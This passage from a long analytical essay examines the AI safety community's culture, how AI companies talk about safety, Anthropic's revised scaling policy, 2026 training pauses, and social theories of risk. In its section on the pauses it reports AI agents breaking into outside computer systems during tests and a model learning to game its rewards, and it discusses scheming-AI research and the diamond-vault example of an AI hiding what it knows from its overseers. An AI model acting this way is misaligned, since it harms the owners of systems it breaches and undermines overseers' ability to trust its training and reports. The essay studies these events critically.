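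People learn from forums what a good contribution looks like. According to Celia Ford's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (Transformer, December 2025), a newcomer who wants to join the Alignment Forum has to gain the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good alignment research on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally is not enough.

The second place is forecasting, which turns safety into a date or a probability. Hendrix mentions that Senator Chuck Schumer, at one of his AI forums, asked each guest for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Someone who had come to talk about wrongful arrests after a faulty face match would have had no number to give, because the question was only about catastrophe.

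The third is research papers. Ahmed's example is watermarking, hiding a pattern in a chatbot's text so that software can later recognise it as machine-written. She considers this a useful but limited repair to a company's product, and objects to the story that often comes with such work, in which the researchers are heroes who will bring about utopia. People who learn the field from such papers may come to see safety as a series of technical fixes on the way to averting disaster. Much of this research appears on forums without peer review, where others build on it quickly because they think time is short.

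The fourth is prize competitions. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge". ARC's standard example was an AI guarding a diamond in a vault. If a thief took the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, the AI might know the diamond was gone while the people watching the screen saw nothing wrong. Entrants had to propose a way to train the AI to tell them. ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to the EA Crux Project, an online wiki. Nobody has won the $50,000 and $100,000 prizes for a solution. Entrants spent days or weeks thinking of safety as the problem of supervising a machine that knows more than its supervisors.

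These activities support one another, because someone can find the field through career advice, become known on a forum, win a prize and then get a job. Ford traces one such set of connections around METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models. METR began as a project of ARC, whose founder, Paul Christiano, used to work at OpenAI. By the time Ford wrote, he had become head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. METR has also hired former staff of 80,000 Hours.

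### Growth since the study

The field is much larger and better funded than when Ahmed and her colleagues began studying it in 2022. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about 20-fold in three years, and that the programme is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. 80,000 Hours made AGI its explicit focus in 2025, according to the Longterm Wiki.

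The study opens with an imaginary undergraduate who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence* and ends up building language models at a company. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes a real group of this kind, a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania whose members are determined to save humanity from AI. They talked about their careers at the club's first general meeting.

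This growth undermines the old recruiting argument because, as Ahmed points out, a cause with this much money is no longer neglected. She asks what the community will do with its power. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that about a fifth of the people on recent *Time* lists of the most influential people in AI come from the safety field, and that philanthropists pay for journalism fellows in major newsrooms. She fears that readers will mistake a niche view for the consensus among AI experts. The *Time* lists are some evidence of the field's prominence, but judging whether its view is niche would also require knowing how many AI experts share it.

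Political influence has been less secure. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls the field's policy successes fragile, since the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order and the European Union moved to weaken and delay its AI Act. Some advocates now want to win over the public instead of officials. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) complains that the field has traditionally excluded the public "by design", and suggests that people's current economic worries could help get existential risk onto the political agenda.

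### Public and core effective altruism

That suggestion resembles what Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher in Europe, has found in effective altruism (EA) as a whole. According to Ahmed's summary in Overthink, Gleiberman distinguishes "public EA" from "core EA". Public EA consists of causes that seem reasonable to most outsiders, such as animal welfare and preventing pandemics. Core EA includes more contestable ideas, such as the possibility that AI will kill everyone, and some transhumanist beliefs. In her account, the public causes act as a Trojan horse for core EA. Gleiberman also compares the movement's structure to that of the Federalist Society, the network of American conservative lawyers.

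If she is right, "AI safety" may work similarly, since outsiders can take it to mean ordinary engineering while insiders take it to mean human survival. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and some colleagues had seen people on forums advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism. That is evidence of deliberate concealment, but she does not say how often it happened.

There is also evidence of openness. In *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, Hilton introduces a long guide that 80,000 Hours wrote mainly for readers who know little about effective altruism, and says directly that it is about reducing existential risks from AI. The Pennsylvania club does not seem to hide its interest in AI behind talk of malaria nets either. The distinction may describe the movement's early years better than its present, when the contested idea attracts many recruits. Most movements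 also lead with their least controversial aims. To show that this one misled people, researchers would have to compare what organisers told newcomers with what they wrote to each other at the same time.

Ahmed doubts that newcomers always notice a difference between the two levels. She has met people wearing effective altruism merchandise who told her they didn't really identify with the movement but liked the community.

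### Interviews with researchers

Ahmed and her colleagues ran a second project, on the daily work of alignment researchers, because documents alone could not show how much of the community's message its members believed. Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, announced the two projects together. The team asked people what working on alignment involved and how they knew they were making progress. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed struck her as very earnest. Not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists, which fits poorly with the picture of one community held together by those ideas.

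*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports 17 semi-structured interviews with AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what might go wrong with advanced AI, which research would reduce existential risk most, and what mistakes the community had made. Many gave the answers an outsider would expect, but the experts disagreed about important questions more than outsiders might assume. The interviewer had asked them to rely on their own understanding and not defer to others, which is a good way to bring out disagreement but can't be used to tell how often they usually defer.

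*The Seeker's Game* comes closer to that question. Its author visited Berkeley in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in alignment. One interviewee, "Adrian", thinks in parables and free association. Before he posts on LessWrong, he rewrites everything with citations and explicit arguments because he expects readers to dismiss it otherwise. Any writer does some of this for an audience, but readers who see only the rewritten version will believe that the forum's members reason in the approved way. The author prepared questions about when people had found it hard to voice an opinion and what alienated them, so the answers can't show how common such pressure is.

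*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), the most systematic study, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 to find out why a field that aims to protect people so rarely studies them directly. The technical researchers surveyed tended to value such research less than others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Yet several technical interviewees complained about their own side's habits, and one interviewee described an "obsession with a single metric", such as an arbitrary harm score from 0 to 100.

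This affects what counts as evidence of safety. To test whether a companion chatbot makes people depressed, researchers can have a language model play the user, as Qiu and colleagues did, or follow real users for several months. Simulations are quick and cheap but may not measure the harm in question. Studies with people need time, money and participants, which Bo and colleagues found to be the main obstacles. Researchers could end up with a technical idea of safety partly because they have the resources to test it.

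Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference. Of those surveyed, 91% were in North America or Europe, and about 71% worked in universities. Of the 17 interviewees, only one was in Asia and only one worked in industry. Ten had some experience of research with people or similar work, so the interviews probably overstate how much the field values it. The study also combines safety and ethics researchers, so it is a poor guide to the community that Ahmed and her colleagues described.

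More fieldwork seems to be coming. The Center for Philosophy of AI included a talk by Santtu Räisänen of Aarhus University, "Gatecrashers and Suspicions at the AI Safety Conference", at the Copenhagen workshop in October 2026.

### The field's replies

A LessWrong post with the Princeton paper's abstract and introduction drew only three comments, though many of the paper's subjects would have seen it there. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't identify its main point, the poster explained that the paper was someone else's, and another comment recommended better formatting. None disputed the findings. The first reader had a point, since the abstract says that understanding this culture is "crucial to evaluating" the community's claims but doesn't say which claims fail.

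A more substantial reply is that the field grew up outside universities, with the separate forums and funders that critics find suspicious, because universities rejected it. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Federal agencies had little interest in funding the work, so researchers turned to donors who already feared advanced AI, many of them effective altruists.

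This explains well how the institutions began, but less well why they remain separate. Saphra says that safety is now a very popular subject in computer science departments. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities in 2023 why they didn't publish in the usual places, the reasons he heard were that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy, not that academics were prejudiced.

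They also say that peer review is too slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Machine learning researchers of every kind now share papers before review, and some reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviewing. Like the safety researchers, the critics thought that ordinary reviewers didn't understand them, and asked sympathetic colleagues to review their work instead. The Princeton study appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue partly for papers that had been hard to get published. Its editors told Hendrix that they considered earlier reviews and had the contributors review one another's papers.

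Ford's article is the fullest criticism from someone close to the field. She accepts that insularity is efficient, because researchers who know each other can collaborate without checking credentials. But the same people fund, employ, befriend and date one another in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, and she thinks groupthink can then be mistaken for truth. One of her examples is the fashion for mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called it misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to the subject keep rediscovering existing methods.

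Ford also quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming" AI to the ape language experiments of 50 years ago. Scientists who hoped that chimpanzees could use language read too much into their signs, and people who fear rogue AI might do the same with a model's behaviour. She does not put all the blame on the community. A former OpenAI researcher told her that staff there could make claims about AI's benefits much more easily than claims about its dangers. Commercial pressure may hide evidence of danger and groupthink may exaggerate it, and an outsider can't easily tell which effect is larger.

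Readers disagreed about the article in the comments at Transformer. One wrote that Anthropic and Redwood Research had since demonstrated the problems that early safety researchers warned about. Another wrote that people who join these organisations without believing in doom are made to feel "crazy or ostracized".

Other insiders have different complaints. *Now What?*, a LessWrong post, compares some recruitment to a pyramid scheme, because nobody would do any research if every recruit just recruited two more. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers helped the leading companies make AI more powerful, until the distinction between alignment research and research that makes AI more powerful had lost most of its meaning. This author worries that the community has brought the future danger closer, unlike Ahmed, whose concern is that it takes money and attention from present harms.

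### How a belief spreads and whether it is true

Ahmed does not always separate how the belief in AI risk spread from whether it is true. She told policymakers, through Hendrix, that the urgency of AI safety was "manufactured" and that instructions for building biological weapons had been on the internet since it began. Finding out whether a chatbot makes those instructions easier to follow requires laboratory tests, not studies of job boards and forums. Similarly, the work at Anthropic and Redwood that one of Ford's readers cited bears on whether the early warnings were right, but not on whether the community is open to outsiders.

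Recruitment still matters if you rely on the experts' agreement. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, an insider's post, warns that people in reading groups may skim the texts, notice that they are confused and still leave believing the conclusions. Agreement from people who do this adds nothing to the case for AI risk. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom* is by a safety researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% but objects to how the community forms its opinions.

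*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such concepts, and the paper suggests that communication should start by explaining them clearly. But people may have learned the terms because they were already worried. Familiarity with a theory also doesn't show that it is true, since its supporters tend to know it better than its critics do, in astrology as well as in climate science.

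Independent checks of the research would be a better guide. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes stricter standards of evidence for the field and reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited a replication, outside audit or external red-team test of its main claim. Navaie concludes that independent verification can't be common. The pilot is weak evidence for that, because one person coded only ten papers, and new papers are unlikely to cite replications when nobody has had time to attempt them. It would be more informative to check after two years how many of the ten results outside researchers had tried to reproduce.

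## Discourse analysis of company safety documents

People outside the field are more likely to see the phrase "AI safety" on a company's website than on a research forum. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all publish pages about how they keep their chatbots safe, both to inform and to reassure readers. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined 75 of these documents to find out what the companies mean by "safety" and how that meaning affects who has power over AI.

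They use critical discourse analysis, a method for identifying wording that supports or hides power relations. "Mistakes were made" is a familiar example, because the speaker admits mistakes without saying who made them.

### Choosing and coding the documents

De and colleagues picked the three companies by their share of the chatbot market, leaving out Microsoft because its documents mostly addressed business customers. They used Google to search each company's website for pages containing any of seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They took the top 25 results for each company, excluding duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. By July 2025 they had 38 updates (such as posts about a new policy or committee), 28 opinion pieces and 9 guidance or research documents.

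The researchers went through the documents in three passes. In the structural pass, they recorded what the companies talked about, using codes such as "Developer Responsibility" and "Enforcement Limitations". Two of the researchers tested and revised the codes on small batches, and one of them then coded the whole set. In the detailed pass, they examined the language, including metaphors and signs of what they called "Cautious Innovation". In the synoptic pass, they compared the results and asked what the companies took for granted or left out.

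Researchers had already studied social media companies in this way. As those companies grew and critics called their services unsafe, they published safety pages. De and colleagues based their choice of keywords on *Safety for Whom?*, a 2022 study of these pages by Gillett, Stardust and Burgess. They summarize the study as finding that talk of safety was often linked to the companies' commercial interest in watching their users. Other research found that online platforms used similar language about free speech and safety to justify quite different policies. This suggests that a company's wording is a weak guide to what it will do, which is a problem for anyone who studies company documents.

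### What the companies write

De and colleagues distinguish responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, from accountability, the obligation to explain and justify harm that has already happened. In their documents, the companies wrote a lot about responsibility and assigned it to many people. To prevent harm from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice, for example, the company should test its model before release, users should not trust the answers more than they deserve, and governments and civil society should provide guidance. But the companies left it unclear who would face consequences if the advice hurt someone.

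The companies also welcomed limited outside oversight, including independent assessments and some enforceable rules, such as a requirement to publish their risk policies. But Google recommended a "cautious approach" to changing liability law and wrote that self-regulation, or regulation shared with government, worked best in the vast majority of cases. It made an exception for uses of AI that could transform society, because leaving those decisions to companies would be undemocratic.

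These documents describe safety as a process that continues after release. OpenAI wrote that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, but that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It therefore released new systems gradually and learned from how people used them. De and colleagues think this emphasis on unpredictability gives companies leeway when something goes wrong.

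The companies build their authority partly by pointing to their expertise. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of its principles, says that safety advocacy alone would not be enough and that the company must be at the cutting edge of AI. If that is right, only the people building the most powerful systems are well placed to make them safe. When OpenAI set up a safety advisory committee, it named its own chief executive as a member and said the committee would consult a retired general, among others.

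Anthropic compared its testing to radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and to flight tests of new aircraft. These comparisons make AI seem dangerous but manageable as long as experts keep watch. Google used more everyday examples, such as a robot barista that throws the cup because this is the quickest way to deliver coffee.

The documents cover many kinds of harm, from bias and misinformation to biological weapons. By contrast, *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, describes executives who presented safety mainly in terms of catastrophe and drew attention away from nearer problems such as lost jobs. It draws partly on the journalist Karen Hao's 2025 book about the company. Both accounts could be accurate, because executives may talk mostly about catastrophe even when their company's website covers many other harms.

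### Two readings of "surgical"

De and colleagues quote a passage from a document in which Anthropic argued for regulation. Anthropic wrote that the rules should be "as surgical as possible" and should not impose burdens "unnecessary or unrelated to the issues at hand". It added that one of the worst things that could happen to efforts to prevent catastrophes would be for people to associate the necessary rules with burdensome or illogical ones.

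A critical discourse analyst would start with the word "surgical". A good surgeon cuts as little as possible, so the metaphor makes a narrow law sound skilful and a broad one clumsy. Nobody favours unnecessary burdens, but the sentence does not specify who decides which burdens are necessary. Legislators who know little about AI may well ask the companies. De and colleagues compare the passage with Anthropic's statement that it welcomes "collaboration from across the AI ecosystem", and conclude that companies use the language of participation while resisting rules that would constrain them.

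A sympathetic reader would point out that Anthropic urged governments to act promptly in the same document, which it would have little reason to do if it wanted no law at all. Someone who really fears a catastrophe also has good reason to fear a bad law, since a backlash against its worst parts could undo the useful ones. On this reading, Anthropic was advising on how to pass a law that would last.

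De and colleagues go a little too far when they describe the passage as a caution against "burdening companies", because Anthropic objected only to unnecessary burdens. But the sympathetic reading accepts the company's motives without evidence. Anthropic's response to an actual bill is a better guide than more close reading, which won't settle the matter. In 2024 it asked for changes that would narrow SB 1047, the California bill on very large models, and then told the governor that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. That assessment shows that Anthropic did not oppose all regulation, though its request to narrow the bill suggests that it may not simply have wanted strong rules.

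### What the sample can support

The search included pages containing any one of seven words, among them "trust", "transparency", "responsibility" and "accountability", so it is unsurprising that these words are common in the documents. A page about responsibility could qualify without mentioning safety. De and colleagues did this deliberately, because they think of safety as including transparency and accountability. But their finding that companies tie safety to shared responsibility is then partly a result of how they collected the documents. They could have searched for "safety" alone and checked which other words appeared more often than on the companies' other pages.

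The finding about accountability is better supported, because De and colleagues found no clear account of who would answer for a harm even though the search favoured pages that used the word. However, 66 of the 75 documents are updates and opinion pieces, where companies rarely discuss who pays for damage. Terms of service, contracts with business customers and court filings would be better places to look.

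Search engines also tend to favour pages that many others link to, and some of those are old. OpenAI's Charter, for example, dates from 2018. Most of the Google quotations come from just two documents, one of which appears to be *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*, a 2019 Google white paper published almost four years before ChatGPT. It contains the remarks on liability and self-regulation, as well as the robot barista. Google may have held the same views in 2025, but a study of how companies talk about generative AI needs more recent evidence of that.

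De and colleagues often write that companies did something "frequently" without saying in how many documents, so readers can't tell how common a pattern is. They acknowledge that three firms can't represent the whole industry and that other readers might interpret the texts differently. They have put their documents and codes online, so someone else could count how many documents show each pattern.

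They write that company communication works as a form of governance, because it shapes what the public expects and leaves less room for accountability. These claims about influence need evidence about readers, whom they did not study. Someone who reads that safety is a shared responsibility might feel reassured, or might suspect that the company is preparing an excuse. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical discourse analysis of two essays on AGI, is more careful. It limits its claims to what the essays do as rhetoric and leaves open whether readers accept or resist them.

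De and colleagues also did not compare what the companies wrote with what they did, although they suggest that there is a gap. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) comes closer, scoring companies on specific indicators using public evidence. Anthropic, for example, got credit for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, but none for supporting its trust and safety team, because the researchers found no evidence that it had. It also got none for helping citizens understand AI, despite its public consultation on a chatbot's rules. These scores partly measure how much a company publishes, so a company that does good work without publicizing it would look worse than it is.

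### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Events since July 2025 allow a more direct test. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out which safeguards its models would need as they became more dangerous. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not put the safeguards in place in time. This was much more specific than a promise to be responsible, because an outsider could conceivably catch the company breaking it.

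On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version without this pledge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped development while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

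Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has a significant lead, or if it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make a convincing case that their own models are safe. In the second situation, it will wait until it can match them. Neither condition would be met in a close race against a careless rival, so Anthropic could go ahead.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the post announcing the rewrite. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and it thought one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for later models.

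The rewrite supports what De and colleagues found about accountability. Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals in place of the pledge. It calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress. One of the first goals, to launch some ambitious research projects on security, was hard to fail. About five weeks later, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had launched the projects, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones.

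But De and colleagues define accountability as an obligation to explain and justify, and by that definition the new policy requires more than the old one. Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on the risks from its models and its reasons for going ahead. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, write that no other leading AI company does this in a structured way. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more positively, because they would rather a company be honest about its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep. They still object that the company mostly reports on itself and that outside review is required only in narrow circumstances. In April, Anthropic gave a trust that helps oversee the company the power to request such reviews. People usually also want accountability to include compensation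 for those harmed, which a report doesn't provide.

Close reading could have given some warning of the change. Williams and Freund point out that the old policy had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same danger level without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments, though he accepts that people could easily get the impression it had tied itself to them. Williams and Freund think the company failed to correct that impression. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its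 word.

De and colleagues were therefore right to be suspicious of how often the companies described their policies as evolving. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document", which leaves room to remove promises as well as add them. But a collection dominated by announcements and opinion pieces was a poor place to look for the clause that mattered most. Reading every version of this one policy, including the footnotes, would have revealed more about how firm the pledge was.

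The rewrite fits less well with the finding that companies want to limit outside oversight. Anthropic now writes that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their systems and whether that case is good enough. This would be a stronger constraint than "surgical" suggests. It would also bind Anthropic's rivals, so the company has both a commercial and a safety reason to want it. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for such rules.

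### The pauses of 2026

Six months after the rewrite, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for safety reasons, after AI agents had got into outside computer systems during tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. OpenAI paused training again in September.

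These decisions cost money and time. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Anthropic had also acted before the incidents came to light. In February it discarded three days of training after it saw a model learning to game its rewards, and in April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

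The companies noticed problems, paused and changed their methods, as their documents said they would. They would have had little reason to do this if they described safety as a continuous process only to excuse early releases, so the pauses complicate that suspicious reading. But the pauses were limited. OpenAI continued other research and its work on products for customers, and neither company stopped developing more capable models.

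OpenAI had used its remark about the limits of the lab to explain why a company must release a system to learn how people will use and abuse it. The remark is true, and Anthropic later admitted that its own audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". But in the 2026 incidents, models under test caused harm without any misuse by the public, and careful, gradual release does little about that danger. OpenAI now writes that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

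The pauses most strongly support De and colleagues' argument about authority. Each company decided for itself when to stop, which work to stop and what would count as safe enough to start again. The comparison with aviation is awkward for the companies here, because after a serious accident a regulator can ground every aircraft of the same model, and the manufacturer doesn't decide when they fly again. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, calls the first pause a positive sign. She argues that pacing means giving a company "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether it chooses to or has to. Axios adds that nothing guarantees the companies will take that time.

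Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company from pacing across the field, and it wants the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way of coordinating pacing across the field. As with its call for third-party oversight, the test will be how it responds to a specific proposal, since supporting a mechanism that doesn't exist yet requires no sacrifice.

The loss of the pledge matters even though Anthropic paused in August, because the pledge covered a different situation. It applied when a model became dangerous faster than the company could build safeguards, and it would have stopped the training of more powerful models altogether. Anthropic had added a note in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and in August it suspended particular training environments and tests, most of which it had restarted by the end of the month. Nobody knows whether it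 would accept a long halt while a competitor caught up. The pledge seemed to cover that case, but the escape clause allowed the company to avoid it.

Using the pauses to check company language is also a problem, because most of what the public knows about them comes from the companies' own posts. These posts are the same kind of document that De and colleagues studied and deserve the same caution. Anthropic says it plans an independent review of the incidents with METR. If reviewers could also see the records of which training runs stopped, when they restarted and who approved it, people would no longer have to rely on the companies' own accounts of the pauses.

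## Risk: what social theory says about calculating and choosing dangers

When Anthropic restarted most of the training it had paused in August 2026, it in effect judged the remaining risk acceptable. On the engineers' definition, every claim that a system is safe depends on a judgement like this. Fearnley and Habli note that the acceptable level varies between industries and applications, and that people base it partly on existing good practice. Companies that train AI agents have very little such practice to draw on compared with airlines, which have decades of it.

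To judge a risk, people also need some idea of its size. Economists and sociologists have long argued about how far anyone can calculate this size, and about why people watch some dangers closely and ignore others.

### Multiplying probability by severity

The usual measure of a risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. If a hospital's software has a 1 in 100 chance of harming 1,000 patients, the expected number harmed is 10, which is the average over many repetitions of the same situation. If an advanced AI system has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, so extinction is by far the larger risk, even if every harm in the hospital were a death. But if the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10 billion, the expected number of deaths falls to 0.8 and the hospital software comes out as the larger risk.

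The ranking changes at a probability of 1 in 800 million, where both risks equal 10. Nobody has measured the probability that AI will cause extinction, and no available experiment could show whether it is above or below that threshold. People who rank extinction first and people who rank it last are therefore both relying on an unmeasured number, and those who rank it last have to be confident that it is smaller than 1 in 800 million.

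Even a correct ranking of the risks would not settle how to spend money. If £1 million would repair the hospital software completely, it would prevent 10 expected harms. If spending the same amount on research cut the 1 in 1,000,000 chance of extinction by one part in 10,000, it would prevent 0.8 expected deaths. Someone could agree that extinction is the larger risk and still repair the software first. If the research cut the chance by one part in 100, it would prevent 80 expected deaths and be the better purchase. But people know even less about how much a research project reduces the danger than about the danger itself.

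### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty, which people often confuse. He used "risk" for cases in which we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. An insurer with records of 100,000 houses can predict roughly how many will burn next year without knowing which ones. Knight used "uncertainty" for cases so unusual that nobody can form such a group. A firm launching a new kind of product, for example, has to rely on its managers' judgement.

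The hospital software could become a risk in Knight's sense, one whose probability can be measured, if many hospitals used it and recorded its mistakes. Extinction can't, because nobody will ever have records from a large group of planets that built advanced AI, so the estimate of "1 in 1,000,000" is an opinion. Researchers can count how often a model under test tries to do something forbidden, but not how often such attempts would end in catastrophe.

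Knight thought such opinions still had some use. He wrote that a person facing a single case behaves the same way whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because the person turns the opinion into a fraction and acts on it. He added that sensible people rarely treat a case as completely isolated, since they expect to face others with similar stakes. He allowed one exception, a decision that risks someone's whole fortune or life.

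Extinction would be that exception for everyone at once. A casino can rely on expected values because it will play thousands of hands, but nobody can play again after losing everything. Some people conclude that we should be more cautious about extinction than the multiplication suggests, and others that the multiplication is uninformative. Knight's distinction is compatible with both views.

### Beck: who produces risks and who defines them

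The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986), in *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, argued that industrial societies had mostly fought over how to share wealth, but that as hunger became less urgent in rich countries, people there increasingly fought over the dangers that industry produced, such as radiation and pesticides. Beck contrasted the personal risks Columbus took with the risks of nuclear waste, which threatens people who had no part in the decision and may not have been born yet.

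People could smell the filth of a medieval city, but they cannot see or taste radiation or traces of pesticide in milk, so they learn of these dangers only from experts and the media. Beck thought this gave scientists, lawyers and journalists great power, because they could make a danger seem larger or smaller. He still considered the dangers real. German forests, for example, were dying, and people argued about what was killing the trees and who should pay.

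Much of this applies to AI. A woman rejected by a hiring model may never learn that a model was involved, let alone that it was biased. The companies that build the most powerful models also write most of the tests and danger thresholds, so they both produce the risks and define them. Beck also observed that risks can be "big business". For example, a company whose model can write convincing scam emails can also sell a service that detects them.

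Beck was suspicious of averages. In 1985 a German council of experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average", although children living near some factories had dangerous levels. Beck pointed out that if one man eats two apples and another eats none, they have eaten one each on average. The expected figure of 10 patients in the hospital example has the same weakness, since all 10 might belong to one ethnic group whose symptoms the software reads badly.

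Beck also expected modern risks to have a "boomerang effect", eventually harming the people who produce or profit from them, as fallout would. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI would harm company executives too. But the idea doesn't fit the hiring model, because its designers are unlikely to apply for the jobs it screens. His later essay, *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* (2009), describes risk as a relation between someone who decides to take it and others who can hardly defend themselves. This description covers both cases better, since neither the job applicants nor the rest of humanity decided to build the system.

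Beck also warned that experts could make an incalculable danger seem legitimate by discussing it in the ordinary language of risk. He exaggerated when he said that private insurers would not cover nuclear plants, since they do so up to a limit and governments cover the rest. His warning still applies when a company lists catastrophe in a table of risk levels with a safeguard beside each level. The table may reassure readers even though nobody knows how well the safeguards would work.

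### Douglas and Wildavsky: why groups choose different dangers

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked how people choose which dangers to attend to if they cannot attend to them all. They argued that a group tends to pick the dangers that help it defend its way of life. One of their examples is the Lele of Zaire, who suffered from many tropical diseases but worried most about lightning, infertility and bronchitis. The Lele linked these misfortunes to particular kinds of wrongdoing, so fear of them helped to enforce good behaviour.

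Their main subject was the United States, where people had become much more worried about pollution and nuclear power. The New York Review of Books described American fears at the time as a triangle, with nuclear war at the top, cancer and reactor meltdowns in the middle, and familiar dangers such as smoking and coal mining at the bottom. Risk analysis became a profession because of the dangers in the middle.

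Douglas and Wildavsky contrasted a complacent "center" of large firms and government departments with an alarmed "border" of voluntary groups. Members of these groups can leave at any time and their leaders can't give orders, so a belief that powerful outsiders are causing a vast and hidden danger helps hold the groups together.

The early AI safety community, with its web forums and fear of an irreversible catastrophe, resembles the border in this account. But so do many campaigners against biased AI, who also blame powerful companies for a harm that is hard to see. One might expect governments, at the centre, to fear threats to public order, and Britain's institute did come to describe its work as security. The theory has more difficulty explaining why many people from the AI safety community did not become complacent when they later took jobs at the centre, in large companies and government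 institutes.

Survey evidence also gives the theory only weak support. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that people's cultural outlook explained only around 5% to 10% of the differences in how risky they thought things were. However, surveys measure individuals, and Douglas and Wildavsky were writing about groups.

*Cultural Theory and Risk*, a review of this research, describes judgements about danger as part of a wider debate about blame, liability and people's right to know. This may be the most useful part of the theory for AI. If an agent being tested breaks into another company's computers, whether people call the cause "misalignment" or "negligence" affects whether they focus on the model or on the managers who approved the test.

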